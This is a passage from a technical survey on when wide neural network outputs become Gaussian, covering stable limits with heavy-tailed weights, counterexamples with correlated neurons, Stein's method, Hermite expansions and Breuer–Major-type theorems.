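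Matthews and colleagues also checked whether the limit describes networks of a practical size. They computed Bayesian predictions for ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons and compared them with those of the matching Gaussian process. The two agreed closely on five of six small datasets. For one of these five, the computation took 44 hours on ten processor cores for the network and seconds for the Gaussian process. The exception was a dataset on the drag of yacht hulls, where the network assigned clearly higher probability to the correct answers. That dataset had the most input dimensions, but only six, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger problems.

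### Output weights with infinite variance

Neal's theorem requires each neuron's contribution to have finite variance. If the activation function is bounded, this condition restricts only the output weights. The hidden weights can have arbitrarily heavy tails, because σ(w·x) stays bounded.

Neal had reason to want the assumption to fail, because each neuron's contribution to the output becomes negligible in the Gaussian limit. Among 10,000 standard Gaussian output weights, the largest has a magnitude of about 4, so with sign neurons and square-root scaling it contributes about 0.04 to an output of order one. No single neuron can then represent a recognisable feature of the data. Two outputs that share a hidden layer also become independent, so learning one does not help in learning the other.

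Suppose instead that the probability of an output weight larger than t in size falls off like t^(−α), with α between 0 and 2. The variance is then infinite. The limits of scaled sums of such variables are the stable distributions. A symmetric stable distribution has the characteristic function exp(−|ct|^α), where c sets its width. At α = 2 this is a Gaussian, and at α = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, whose density falls off like 1/t². Multiplying p copies of the characteristic function gives exp(−p|ct|^α), so a sum of p independent copies is p^(1/α) times as wide as one of them. The network must therefore use the scaling

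f(x) = p^(−1/α) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x).

For α = 2 this means dividing by √p, and for Cauchy weights (α = 1) it means dividing by p. The average of p independent Cauchy variables is exactly as spread out as a single one.

The limit follows almost as in the Gaussian case. If the a_i are stable, averaging over a_i first gives one scaled term the characteristic function E[exp(−c^α |t|^α |σ(w·x)|^α / p)]. For large p this is roughly 1 − c^α |t|^α E[|σ(w·x)|^α]/p, and its p-th power tends to

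exp(−c^α |t|^α E[|σ(w·x)|^α]).

Neal had obtained this limit for the output at a single input. Der and Lee completed the argument for any finite set of inputs by replacing tσ(w·x) with Σ_j t_j σ(w·x_j), as in step 4 of the Gaussian proof. The limit is a stable process, a random function for which every weighted sum of its values has a stable distribution. They also showed that the output weights do not need to have a stable distribution, as long as their tails fall off at the right rate.

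Single neurons remain visible in this limit because the largest of p such weights is itself of order p^(1/α), like the whole sum. Take sign neurons with standard Cauchy output weights. The probability that |a_i| exceeds a large number t is about 2/(πt), so the expected number of neurons that contribute more than u to the output is

p × 2/(π p u) = 2/(πu),

at any large width. On average 6.4 neurons contribute more than 0.1 and 0.64 contribute more than 1. The largest contribution exceeds 0.92 in half of all networks, while the output as a whole exceeds 1 in size in half of them. In Neal's description, the large weights come from a Poisson process, the standard model for rare independent events.

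These neurons change what the random functions look like. When the neurons are step-shaped and the input is one-dimensional, each neuron makes f jump at one point. With Gaussian output weights, all the jumps are tiny and f resembles Brownian motion. With Cauchy weights, Der and Lee find a process with a few large jumps, each caused by one neuron with a large output weight. For networks with several outputs, Neal suggests making each neuron's output weights dependent on each other, so that a neuron that strongly affects one output tends to strongly affect the others. In a Gaussian limit, this dependence would disappear unless the weights were also correlated.

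Infinite variance does not always rule out a Gaussian limit. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) includes the borderline case in which the tail probability falls off like t^(−2). The variance then diverges only logarithmically, and the sum becomes Gaussian when divided by a multiple of √(p ln p). Dividing by √p instead would make the output grow slowly without limit.

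### Stable limits in deep networks and in practice

*Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020) extended the stable limit to deep networks. Jung and colleagues then generalised it to weights that need only have suitable tails, with a value of α that can differ between layers. The conditional argument still applies. If the last hidden layer is held fixed and the output weights are stable, the output is exactly stable, and its scale depends on the average of |σ(z_i)|^α, which replaces the average of σ(z_i)² in the Gaussian case. The dependence between neurons fades as this average converges.

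Unbounded activation functions are harder to handle than in the Gaussian case. If the hidden weights are also stable with index α, so is the pre-activation, and its α-th absolute moment is infinite. For ReLU neurons E[|σ(w·x)|^α] is then infinite too, and the scaling p^(−1/α) is wrong. In *Wide stable neural networks*, Soto (2024) therefore restricts the theory to activation functions that grow more slowly than linearly, and proves that the networks converge as whole functions, not just at finitely many inputs. With a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh, the theorem requires α > d/(d + 1), which is 0.5 for one input dimension and 0.99 for a hundred, so Cauchy weights (α = 1) qualify in any dimension. The intended use is reconstructing images or signals with sharp edges, which a prior favouring smooth functions would blur.

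Heavy-tailed initial weights are uncommon in practice, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, so the Gaussian limit covers most networks before training. The main reasons to study stable limits are what they can represent and reports of heavy-tailed weights in trained networks. The main drawback of stable limits is computational, and as late as 2022, Neal wrote that there was no feasible way to do Bayesian inference directly with the limiting process.

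One way around this uses the fact that a symmetric stable variable is a Gaussian with a random variance. If each output weight has its own random variance, f is a Gaussian process once those variances are known, and the usual formulas apply. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses this to build an inference method for networks with one hidden layer. The number of operations grows like n^(d+2) for n training examples and d input dimensions, so 100 examples take about 10^8 operations in two dimensions and 10^24 in ten.

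Loría and Bhadra (2024), in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning Under Infinite Variance Prior Weights*, remove this obstacle and extend the approach to deep networks. In each layer after the first, they multiply all the weights by one shared random factor, chosen so that each weight has infinite variance. Given these factors, every layer follows the ordinary Gaussian recursion under square-root scaling, so the kernel is random and can be learned from data. In their simulations and on standard benchmark datasets, the method predicted better than the alternatives they tested.

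The drawback is that individual neurons no longer stand out. A large factor in a layer increases the contribution of all its neurons, but each neuron's share still vanishes as the width grows. This is closer to Williams's shared random variance than to the few influential neurons that Neal wanted. A shared factor on the output layer alone would not even change the average prediction from noise-free data, because Der and Lee show that multiplying a Gaussian process by a random constant leaves that average unchanged. Factors in earlier layers matter more because the biases do not scale with them, so these factors change the shape of the kernel.

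## How weak the correlations must be

Neurons generally depend on one another unless the weights are random and independent and the input is fixed. When they are dependent, theorists usually justify the Gaussian step by calling them weakly correlated. Hilhorst (2009) writes in *Central limit theorems for correlated variables* that a version of the theorem remains true for "sufficiently weakly correlated" variables. The difficulty is what "sufficiently" means. Covariances determine the variance of the output, but not the shape of its distribution. The networks below have bounded neurons and output weights all equal to 1, and none has a standard Gaussian output at large width.

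### A common factor

Suppose the weights are fixed and the input is random, as in case (b). The input has p + 1 independent standard Gaussian entries, g and z_1, ..., z_p, and neuron i computes h_i = sign(g + z_i). Any two pre-activations share g, so their correlation is 1/2. By the arcsine formula for sign neurons, the correlation between the activations is then (2/π) arcsin(1/2) = 1/3.

For fixed g, the neurons are independent with mean 2Φ(g) − 1, where Φ(g) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below g. By the law of large numbers, their average tends to this mean. Since Φ(g) is uniform between 0 and 1, the average tends to a uniform variable on [−1, 1]. Under square-root scaling at a width of 10,000, the output is spread almost evenly between −100 and 100.

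Correlations much smaller than 1/3 can also make the output non-Gaussian. If g is replaced by 3r/√p, where r is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then at a width of 10,000 every pre-activation shifts by 0.03 and the mean of every neuron by about 0.024, all in the same direction. The correlation between two neurons is now only 0.0006, but the shifts add up to 2.4 in the scaled output. The output is therefore an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −2.4 and 2.4. If r is a standard Gaussian instead, the output is Gaussian with variance 6.7. The covariances are practically the same in both cases, so no condition on covariances alone can distinguish the two networks.

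Blum, Chernoff and colleagues (1958) prove in *Central limit theorems for interchangeable processes* that if neurons are independent apart from a shared random mean of order 1/√p, their scaled sum tends to a standard Gaussian plus an independent variable. This variable has the limiting distribution of √p times the shared mean. By a theorem of Harald Cramér, the limit is Gaussian only if the added variable is Gaussian.

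### A common scale

The scaled sum can also have a non-Gaussian limit when the neurons are exactly uncorrelated. Let h_i = s·ε_i, where the ε_i are independent random signs and s is shared by all neurons, with s² equal to 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. For i ≠ j, the average of h_i h_j is E[s²] E[ε_i] E[ε_j] = 0, and every neuron has variance 1. For a given s, the scaled sum tends to a Gaussian with variance s². Averaged over s, the limit is an equal mixture of Gaussians with variances 0.5 and 1.5.

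The mixture has variance 1 and fourth moment 3E[s⁴] = 3.75, so its excess kurtosis is 0.75. It has a single peak and could look Gaussian in a rough histogram. But its absolute value exceeds 3 with probability 0.72%, compared with 0.27% for a standard Gaussian.

Random networks can produce such mixtures. Asao, Sakamoto and Takagi (2022), in *Convergence of neural networks to Gaussian mixture distribution*, prove that when only the last hidden layer of a deep random network becomes wide, the output at a single input tends to a mixture of Gaussians centred on zero. The earlier layers supply the shared random scale. In the limit, the excess kurtosis is three times the ratio of the variance of the squared scale to the square of its mean. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, Gaussian weights and no biases, that ratio is 5/p₁, as in the previous section, where p₁ is the width of the first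 layer. The excess kurtosis is therefore 15/p₁. A first layer of 20 neurons gives 0.75, as in the example above, and widening the second layer does not remove it.

### Neurons that are independent in pairs

Pairwise independence is a stronger condition than zero covariance, but it is not enough either. Take m independent fair bits b, and one neuron for every non-zero pattern s of m bits. The neuron computes cos(π s·b), which is +1 if b has an even number of ones at the positions where s is 1, and −1 if the number is odd. Each of these p = 2^m − 1 parity neurons is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any two are independent, because their patterns differ in some position, and flipping the bit of b at that position flips one neuron and leaves the other unchanged.

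If all the bits are zero, every neuron equals +1. For any other b, half of all 2^m patterns give +1 and half give −1. The all-zero pattern gives +1 but has no neuron, so the neurons sum to −1. With m = 10, the 1,023 neurons therefore sum to 1,023 with probability 1/1,024 and to −1 otherwise. Under square-root scaling, the output has variance exactly 1, but it is about 32 for one input in 1,024 and about −0.03 for the rest. As m grows, the output converges to zero.

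Avanzi, Boglioni Beaulieu and colleagues (2020), in *A counterexample to the central limit theorem for pairwise independent random variables*, survey many constructions of this kind, the earliest from 1965. They note that the law of large numbers still holds under pairwise independence. The network's output under mean-field scaling therefore still converges to its mean, and only the claim that its fluctuations are Gaussian fails.

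Making every triple independent does not solve the problem. Take two groups of k random signs, u_1, …, u_k and v_1, …, v_k, and one neuron u_i v_j for each of the p = k² pairs. Any three of these neurons are independent, but u_1v_1, u_1v_2, u_2v_1 and u_2v_2 always multiply to 1. The scaled sum factorises:

f = (Σ_i u_i/√k) (Σ_j v_j/√k).

The sum tends to a product of two independent Gaussians, which has an excess kurtosis of 6, even though at a width of 10,000 only about six in every 100 million sets of four neurons are dependent. *A completion of counterexamples to the classical central limit theorem* (Raič, 2025) uses the same arrangement to show that sums of triplewise independent variables can have a non-Gaussian limit whatever the variables' common distribution, as long as it has finite variance and is not constant. Restricting the distribution of individual neurons therefore cannot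 rule out such cases.

### Four neurons at a time

The fourth cumulant shows where the last three networks go wrong. For centred neurons it is

κ₄(f) = (1/p²) Σ_{i,j,k,l} κ(h_i, h_j, h_k, h_l),

where the sum runs over all p⁴ ordered choices of four neurons, including repeats. The mixed cumulant κ(h_i, h_j, h_k, h_l) is E[h_i h_j h_k h_l] minus the three products of covariances that come from splitting the four neurons into two pairs.

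With the common scale, the excess kurtosis comes from choices of four neurons in which two neurons each appear twice. The mixed cumulant of each such choice is the covariance of the two neurons' squares, which is 0.25. About 3p² ordered choices have this form, for a total excess kurtosis of 0.75. The squares of parity neurons are constant, so their excess kurtosis comes from sets of four different neurons whose product is always 1. Only about one set in 1,000 has this property, but these sets are enough to give an excess kurtosis of about 1,019.

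Pairwise conditions determine the output's variance, but a Gaussian output also requires conditions on the joint dependence of four neurons. If the output has variance of order one and its fourth moment converges along with its distribution, a Gaussian limit requires the sum of the fourth-order mixed cumulants, which has p⁴ terms, to be much smaller than p².

This is still not sufficient in general. Avanzi and colleagues describe a 1998 construction by Pruss in which, for any chosen K, every K of the ±1 variables are independent, but the scaled sum has no Gaussian limit. With K = 4, the excess kurtosis is −2/p, the same as for independent signs. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (2008) reports no general counterpart of Lindeberg's condition for correlated variables, so the available theorems all assume additional structure.

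It is risky to infer the limit of a correlated sum from simulations without a proof. Researchers had identified the limits of some correlated sums as q-Gaussians, a family of curves that generalises the Gaussian. Hilhorst and Schehr (2007) calculated those limits exactly in *A note on q-Gaussians and non-Gaussians in statistical mechanics* and found that they were different functions, though numerically very close to q-Gaussians.

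### Exchangeable neurons

One useful structure is symmetry under reordering, called exchangeability. Bruno de Finetti showed that any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture, which can be generated by picking a distribution F at random and then drawing the variables independently from F. The common factor and the common scale both have this form, since fixing g or s makes the neurons independent and identically distributed.

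Suppose the variables have mean 0 and variance 1 overall, and let m(F) and q(F) be the mean and the mean square of a draw from F. For two different variables,

E[X_i X_j] = E[m(F)²] and Cov(X_i², X_j²) = Var(q(F)).

If both covariances are zero, then m(F) is always 0 and q(F) is always 1, and the classical theorem gives the same standard Gaussian for every F. Blum and colleagues also prove the converse, so the scaled sum of an infinite exchangeable sequence becomes standard Gaussian if and only if the variables are uncorrelated and so are their squares. The common factor violates the first condition because the variables have a covariance of 1/3, and the common scale violates the second because the squares have a covariance of 0.25.

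For a single infinite sequence, this allows little dependence. The distribution of a ±1 variable depends only on its mean, so exchangeable sign neurons that are uncorrelated must be independent. Blum and colleagues also show that if the theorem holds for every bounded function of the variables, the variables are independent. So if the pre-activations in such a sequence are dependent, the sum may still be Gaussian with the same variance as for independent neurons under some bounded activation functions, but not under all of them.

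There is more room if the dependence can shrink as the network gets wider. Blum and colleagues allow a new exchangeable sequence at each width p, again with mean 0 and variance 1, and prove that the scaled sum of its first p terms becomes standard Gaussian under three conditions:

1. E[X_1 X_2] is much smaller than 1/p.
2. E[X_1² X_2²] tends to 1.
3. E|X_1|³ is much smaller than √p.

Bounded neurons always meet condition 3. The conditions are not necessary, but Blum and colleagues point out that none of them can be weakened much, because a sequence can narrowly violate any one, satisfy the other two and fail to have the Gaussian limit. The network with the shared shift 3r/√p is an example for condition 1, with a covariance of about 5.7/p.

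Matthews and colleagues use this theorem to prove their result on deep random networks. The covariances in those networks are exactly zero, so most of the proof is devoted to condition 2, which they establish one layer at a time.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Shuffling the parity neurons at random makes them exchangeable without changing their sum, and the shuffled neurons satisfy all three conditions, but the sum is still −1 almost always. The theorem does not apply because an infinite exchangeable sequence of uncorrelated signs would be independent, and these neurons are not. Chernoff and Teicher (1958), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Sums of Interchangeable Random Variables*, proved a separate theorem for finite collections whose total is constant. They left open the case of collections that neither have a constant total nor extend to an infinite sequence, which includes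 the parity neurons. Randomly initialised networks meet this requirement, since one can always draw more neurons from the same distribution. For a particular trained network, there may be no such distribution.

### Neighbours and distance

Physicists usually rely on distance instead of symmetry. According to Hilhorst, Gaussians are common in physics because most interactions are short-range, which makes distant variables effectively independent. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* gives a rule of thumb based on this idea. If correlations extend over a length ξ in a system of size L, the system behaves like a collection of independent blocks of size ξ. The sum becomes Gaussian if L/ξ grows without limit. If ξ grows in proportion to L, the number of blocks stays finite, and the limit is generally not Gaussian.

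The standard example of the theorem failing is the Ising model, a grid of ±1 spins in which neighbours tend to agree. At its critical temperature, the correlation between two spins falls off only as a power of the distance between them. Hilhorst notes that at this temperature the suitably scaled sum of the spins in the two-dimensional model has a distribution with two peaks, even though every spin is bounded.

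In the 1950s, Rosenblatt proved a central limit theorem for sequences in *A central limit theorem and a strong mixing condition*. The theorem requires finite moments of order slightly above two and strong mixing, which means that parts of the sequence become nearly independent as the gap between them grows.

Mixing rarely applies to hidden neurons, because they have no natural order. Neuron 7 is no closer to neuron 8 than to neuron 800, and in a fully connected network every neuron receives the whole input. To use mixing, one would first have to order the neurons so that distant ones are nearly independent, and usually no such ordering exists.

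Theorems on local dependence do not require the neurons to be ordered. *Normal approximation under local dependence* assumes only that certain sets of variables are independent of everything outside their "neighborhoods". If each neuron has at most D neighbors, the important quantity is roughly p/(D + 1). *A truncated-moment Berry–Esseen bound for dependency graphs* (Janisch, 2026) illustrates this with independent groups of D + 1 identical variables, where p terms amount to only p/(D + 1) independent ones. The paper proves a general error bound of this type, which had been a conjecture since 2003. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra produced the proof, including a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The constant in the bound is 250,000, so the bound is more useful for identifying harmless dependence than for estimating errors at realistic widths. For bounded neurons whose sum has variance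 of order p, the bound goes to zero if D grows more slowly than p^(1/4).

Some networks meet this condition. If the input entries are independent and each neuron receives five consecutive entries, starting at a different position, a neuron shares entries with at most eight others, so D is at most 8 at any width. In a fully connected network, D is generally p − 1, so the sum has only one effective term.

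### Stein's method

Janisch's proof uses a technique that Charles Stein introduced in 1972 for sums of dependent variables. Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, starts from the identity

E[f′(Z)] = E[Z f(Z)],

which holds for a standard Gaussian Z and every smooth function f that does not grow too fast. (Here f is any such function, not the network.) It follows from integration by parts, because the Gaussian density φ satisfies φ′(z) = −zφ(z). No other distribution satisfies the identity for all such f, so the gap between the two sides can measure how far a variable W is from Gaussian.

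To make this precise, take a test function h and solve the equation f′(w) − w f(w) = h(w) − E[h(Z)] for f. Inserting W and averaging gives

E[h(W)] − E[h(Z)] = E[f′(W) − W f(W)].

The right-hand side involves only W. If the slope of h never exceeds 1 in absolute value, then |f′| ≤ √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and |f″| ≤ 2. The largest difference on the left over all such h is the Wasserstein distance between W and Z, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

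Now let W = (1/√p) Σ_i X_i, where the X_i are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let W_i be the same sum without term i. Ross's argument leaves out one term at a time:

1. E[W f(W)] equals (1/√p) Σ_i E[X_i f(W)]. Since X_i is independent of W_i, E[X_i f(W_i)] is zero, and subtracting it gives (1/√p) Σ_i E[X_i (f(W) − f(W_i))].
2. W and W_i differ only by X_i/√p, so f(W) − f(W_i) equals (X_i/√p) f′(W), with an error of at most X_i²/p.
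3. Therefore E[W f(W)] equals E[f′(W) · (1/p) Σ_i X_i²], with an error of at most p^(−3/2) Σ_i E|X_i|³. For bounded neurons this error is of order 1/√p.
4. What remains of E[f′(W) − W f(W)] is small if the mean square (1/p) Σ_i X_i² is close to 1. The variance of the mean square contains the covariances Cov(X_i², X_j²), as in the theorem for exchangeable variables.

The argument does not require full independence. Step 1 works whenever X_i averages to zero given the sum of the other terms, and step 4 works whenever the mean square converges to 1. The common-scale example satisfies the first condition because each ε_i is an independent sign, but it fails at step 4 because its mean square is s² at every width. The parity neurons fail at step 1, although their mean square is exactly 1. With m = 10, the other 1,022 neurons sum to 0 when X_i = −1, and to −2 or 1,022 when X_i = +1, so their sum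 determines X_i.

When dependence is local, Ross leaves out a neuron's whole neighbourhood instead of the neuron alone. The mean square then becomes a sum of products X_i X_j over neighbouring pairs, and each term in the variance of that sum involves up to four different neurons.

In a random network, independent output weights with mean zero guarantee step 1. The contribution a_i σ(z_i) averages to zero whatever the other neurons do, even in a deep network, so we only need to control the mean square. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) applies a more elaborate form of Stein's method to deep networks with non-Gaussian weights. At a single input, the output still approaches a Gaussian if the number of layers grows with the width, up to order (log p)^(1/3). When the weights are fixed and only the input is random, the output weights no longer guarantee step 1.

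## Fixed weights and a random input

In case (b), the weights are fixed and the input is random, so whether the output is Gaussian depends on the particular weights. Most of the theory assumes that the d entries of x are independent standard Gaussians and that every hidden weight vector has length one. Each pre-activation is then a standard Gaussian, and pre-activations i and j are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ_ij = w_i·w_j. For random weight vectors, this correlation is typically about 1/√d in size.

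### Covariances from the Hermite expansion

The Hermite polynomials turn correlations between pre-activations into covariances between activations. The first few, normalised, are H_0 = 1, H_1 = z, H_2 = (z² − 1)/√2 and H_3 = (z³ − 3z)/√6. When z is a standard Gaussian, each has mean square 1 and any two are uncorrelated. Every activation function with a finite mean square has a Hermite expansion

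σ(z) = Σ_k c_k H_k(z), with c_k = E[σ(z) H_k(z)].

The coefficient c_0 is the mean of the activation, and the squares of the other coefficients add up to its variance. Odd functions such as tanh have only odd-degree terms, and even functions have only even-degree ones.

The covariance formula follows in three steps.

1. The polynomials H_k are the coefficients in the series exp(tz − t²/2) = Σ_k t^k H_k(z)/√(k!).
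2. Let u and v be standard Gaussians with correlation ρ. Since su + tv is Gaussian with variance s² + t² + 2ρst, the average of exp(su − s²/2) exp(tv − t²/2) is exp(ρst).
3. Expanding exp(ρst) gives only terms in which s and t have the same power. Comparing coefficients shows that E[H_j(u) H_k(v)] equals ρ^k if j = k and zero otherwise.

The covariance between two activations is therefore

Cov(σ_i, σ_j) = Σ_{k≥1} c_k² ρ_ij^k.

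For sign neurons, c_1² = 2/π and c_3² = 1/(3π), the first two coefficients of the arcsine formula derived earlier for the sign kernel. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) write the covariance matrix of the degree-k terms as c_k² times the matrix whose entries are the correlations ρ_ij raised to the power k.

The activation function determines how much of a neuron's variance belongs to each degree:

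| Activation function | Linear (k = 1) | Quadratic (k = 2) | Degree 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| erf(z/√2) | 95.5% | 0 | 4.5% |
| Sign | 63.7% | 0 | 36.3% |
| ReLU | 73.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% |

The higher the degree, the less correlated the terms of two neurons are. At d = 10,000, a typical ρ_ij is 0.01, so the correlation is 0.01 between the linear terms, 0.0001 between the quadratic terms and 0.000001 between the cubic terms.

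### The linear and quadratic parts of the output

Summing over neurons splits the centred output into a linear part, a quadratic part and a higher-degree part, which are uncorrelated with one another. The linear part is

c_1 v·x, with v = (1/√p) Σ_i a_i w_i.

It is a weighted sum of the Gaussian entries of x, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width and for any weights, even if the neurons are strongly correlated. The correlations affect only its variance, c_1²|v|². A central limit theorem is needed only for the other two parts.

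The quadratic part can be written as x·Bx minus its mean, where B is the d × d matrix

B = (c_2/√(2p)) Σ_i a_i w_i w_iᵀ.

Rotating x to align its axes with the eigenvectors of B leaves its distribution unchanged and turns the quadratic part into Σ_j λ_j (z_j² − 1), where the λ_j are the d eigenvalues of B and the z_j are independent standard Gaussians. The terms of this sum are independent, unlike the neurons, so Lindeberg's theorem applies again. The term for direction j has variance 2λ_j². Let r be the largest |λ_j| divided by the Frobenius norm of B, √(Σ_j λ_j²). The quadratic part, divided by its standard deviation, becomes Gaussian if and only if r tends to zero, which means that the largest share of the variance from any single direction tends to zero.

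The excess kurtosis leads to the same criterion, because it equals 12 Σ_j λ_j⁴ / (Σ_j λ_j²)², which lies between 12r⁴ and 12r². David Nualart and Giovanni Peccati proved in 2005 that a vanishing excess kurtosis guarantees a Gaussian limit for sums of Hermite polynomials of one fixed degree in Gaussian variables, though not for sums in general. This result is known as the fourth moment theorem.

Wen and colleagues illustrate both extremes. If B has a fixed Frobenius norm and its largest eigenvalue tends to zero, the quadratic part converges to a Gaussian. If B has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the quadratic part is a multiple of z² − 1, a centred chi-squared variable with an excess kurtosis of 12.

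The input dimension d also limits how close the quadratic part can get to a Gaussian. Since B has only d eigenvalues, the excess kurtosis of the quadratic part is at least 12/d, however wide the network is. With ten input numbers, it is at least 1.2.

### Higher degrees and the Breuer–Major theorem

The part of degree three and above has no such reduction to independent terms. The standard tool for it is a theorem that Breuer and Major published in 1983. It concerns a sequence of standard Gaussians z_1, z_2, … in which the correlation ρ(i − j) depends only on the distance between positions, and a function F with mean zero and finite variance under a standard Gaussian. The Hermite rank q of F is the smallest degree k ≥ 1 whose coefficient c_k is not zero. If

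Σ_j |ρ(j)|^q < ∞,

where j runs over all integers, then (1/√p) Σ_i F(z_i) tends to a Gaussian with mean zero and variance Σ_j Σ_k c_k² ρ(j)^k. The original proof computed the cumulants, according to *Quantitative Breuer-Major Theorems* (2010), which adds that theorems based on mixing generally cannot replace this result. The name now covers any central limit theorem that combines Hermite ranks with summable correlations, as *Breuer-Major-Donsker invariance principle* (2026) notes.

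*Lectures on Gaussian approximations with Malliavin calculus* (2012) points out that the theorem includes the classical central limit theorem as a special case. Any random variable with finite variance has the same distribution as some function F of a standard Gaussian. If the Gaussians are independent, ρ(j) is zero except at j = 0, so the sum in the condition equals 1.

A higher Hermite rank makes the condition easier to meet, because it raises small correlations to a higher power. Suppose ρ(j) is positive and falls off like |j|^(−0.4). For F(z) = z³ − 3z, which has rank 3, the terms in the condition's sum fall off like |j|^(−1.2), so that sum converges and the limit is Gaussian. For F(z) = z² − 1, which has rank 2, they fall off like |j|^(−0.8) and the sum diverges. The sum of neurons then needs a divisor larger than √p, and its scaled limit is non-Gaussian. In *Phase Transitions in the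 Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci (2026) review this split between Gaussian and non-Gaussian limits. They find a similar one in very deep random networks of infinite width, for quantities such as the share of inputs on a sphere for which the output exceeds a given level.

Hidden neurons have no positions, so their correlations do not depend on a distance. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, quote a more general version by Bardet and Surgailis that allows any correlations ρ_ij and a different function F_i for each neuron. (They apply it to a sum over training examples, as seen by one neuron with random weights.) In terms of neurons, it has five conditions:

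1. The pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and every F_i has mean zero, finite variance and Hermite rank at least q.
2. The sum Σ_j |ρ_ij|^q stays below one constant for all neurons i and all widths.
3. The part of this sum with |i − j| > K, averaged over i, tends to zero as K grows, uniformly in the width.
4. As the width grows, F_i approaches a function that varies continuously with i/p.
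5. The variance of the scaled sum converges to a positive number.

Most activation functions have Hermite rank 1, and random weights violate condition 2 when q = 1. At p = d = 10,000, the sum of |ρ_ij| over the other neurons is about 80, and it keeps growing if p and d grow together. But the linear part is Gaussian anyway, so we can remove it first. For an odd activation function, the remainder has rank 3, and the sum of |ρ_ij|³ over the other neurons is about 0.016. This sum goes to zero as p and d grow together, so conditions 2 and 3 hold whatever the order of the neurons. We can therefore sort the neurons by output weight, which satisfies condition 4 if the output weights are bounded and fill an interval without gaps.

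With a quadratic term, the rank is 2 and the sum of ρ_ij² over the other neurons is about p/d. This sum is bounded in the proportional regime, but all the other neurons contribute equally to it, so condition 3 fails. The criterion for the eigenvalues of B is then needed instead.

If the parts of different degrees each become Gaussian, they also become jointly Gaussian and independent. This follows from a theorem of Giovanni Peccati and Ciprian Tudor that is special to polynomials in Gaussian variables.

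### Nearly orthogonal weights and an odd activation function

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, prove a central limit theorem with explicit conditions on the weights. It covers the output f(x) together with a teacher's pre-activation t·x, where t is a fixed vector of length one. Both depend on the same Gaussian input, and all weights are fixed. The conditions are:

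1. The vectors t, w_1, …, w_p are nearly orthogonal and have length close to one. Every product of two different vectors, and every deviation of a squared length from 1, is at most κ/√p, where κ may grow more slowly than p^(1/8) by some fixed power of p.
2. The matrix W with rows w_i has a spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, of at most a power of log p.
3. The activation function is odd, not linear, and has bounded first, second and third derivatives.

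For a test function that is differentiable in f and grows at most polynomially in it, the theorem compares its average with the average under a Gaussian model. In the model, c_1 w_i·x + μξ_i replaces the activation of neuron i, where the ξ_i are independent standard Gaussians and μ² is the variance of the nonlinear terms. The difference between the two averages is at most a power of log p times

(1 + max_i |a_i| (1 + κ⁴)) / √p,

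multiplied by a factor that stays bounded if the mean square of the output weights does. No output weight may therefore be too large. The factor κ⁴ explains the exponent 1/8 in condition 1, since κ⁴ has to grow more slowly than √p.

Independent Gaussian hidden weights with variance 1/d meet the first two conditions with high probability in the proportional regime. With such weights and p = d = 10,000, the largest of the 50 million correlations is about 0.056. Tanh and erf satisfy condition 3, but ReLU does not because it is not odd, and sign does not because it is not continuous. Hu and Lu regard the restriction to odd functions as a limitation of their proof and expect the two models to be equivalent for functions such as ReLU too.

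The proof uses Stein's method. The model's noise terms ξ_i are independent, so the theorem treats the nonlinear parts of different neurons as uncorrelated. This is accurate for an odd function, because the largest covariances between those parts are of order ρ_ij³. An odd function has no quadratic term, which would add covariances of order ρ_ij² that are never negative.

Because the theorem holds for any fixed output weights, it also covers trained ones, as long as the input is new. Hu and Lu study training that adjusts only the output weights, by solving a convex problem with a suitable penalty on large weights. They show that the largest trained weight is then at most a power of log p with high probability, and they use this bound to prove that training and test errors match those of the Gaussian model.

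The theorem does not apply to the training inputs. Hu and Lu trained the output weights of a tanh network with p = 900 and d = 600 on 1,800 examples. The outputs on those examples did not follow a Gaussian, and the discrepancy grew as the penalty on large weights shrank. Each training example influences each weight only slightly, but the network adds up 900 of these influences when it processes that example again. Hu and Lu's proof avoids this problem by using weights trained without that example.

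### A bound that allows strongly correlated neurons

A single pair of hidden weight vectors with correlation 0.5 violates the first condition of Hu and Lu at large widths. The theorem of Goldt and colleagues in their paper on generative models tolerates some such pairs and does not require σ to be odd. It assumes that:

1. every w_i has length one;
2. σ has three derivatives, and the averages of σ⁴, (σ′)² and (σ″)² under a standard Gaussian are bounded;
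3. the output weights are bounded.

A Lipschitz function, meaning one with bounded slope, can replace the smooth σ at the cost of a slower rate, so ReLU qualifies.

The correlations enter through two matrices. Let R be the matrix of all ρ_ij, let R̃ be the same matrix with zeros on the diagonal, and let ∘ denote multiplication entry by entry. Then

M₁ = (1/√p) (c_1² R̃² + c_2² R̃² ∘ R),

M₂ = c_2² (R̃ ∘ R̃)² + c_3² (R̃ ∘ R̃)² ∘ R.

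For one output f with output weights a and one teacher pre-activation t·x, the distance between their joint distribution and the Gaussian with the same means and covariances is at most a constant times

a·M₁a/p + √(a·M₂a/p) + (1/√p) Σ_i (t·w_i)² + (1 + Σ_{i≠j} ρ_ij⁴)/√p.

The distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of a test function applied to a weighted sum of f and t·x, where the test function's second and third derivatives are at most 1. The full theorem covers any fixed number of outputs and teacher pre-activations.

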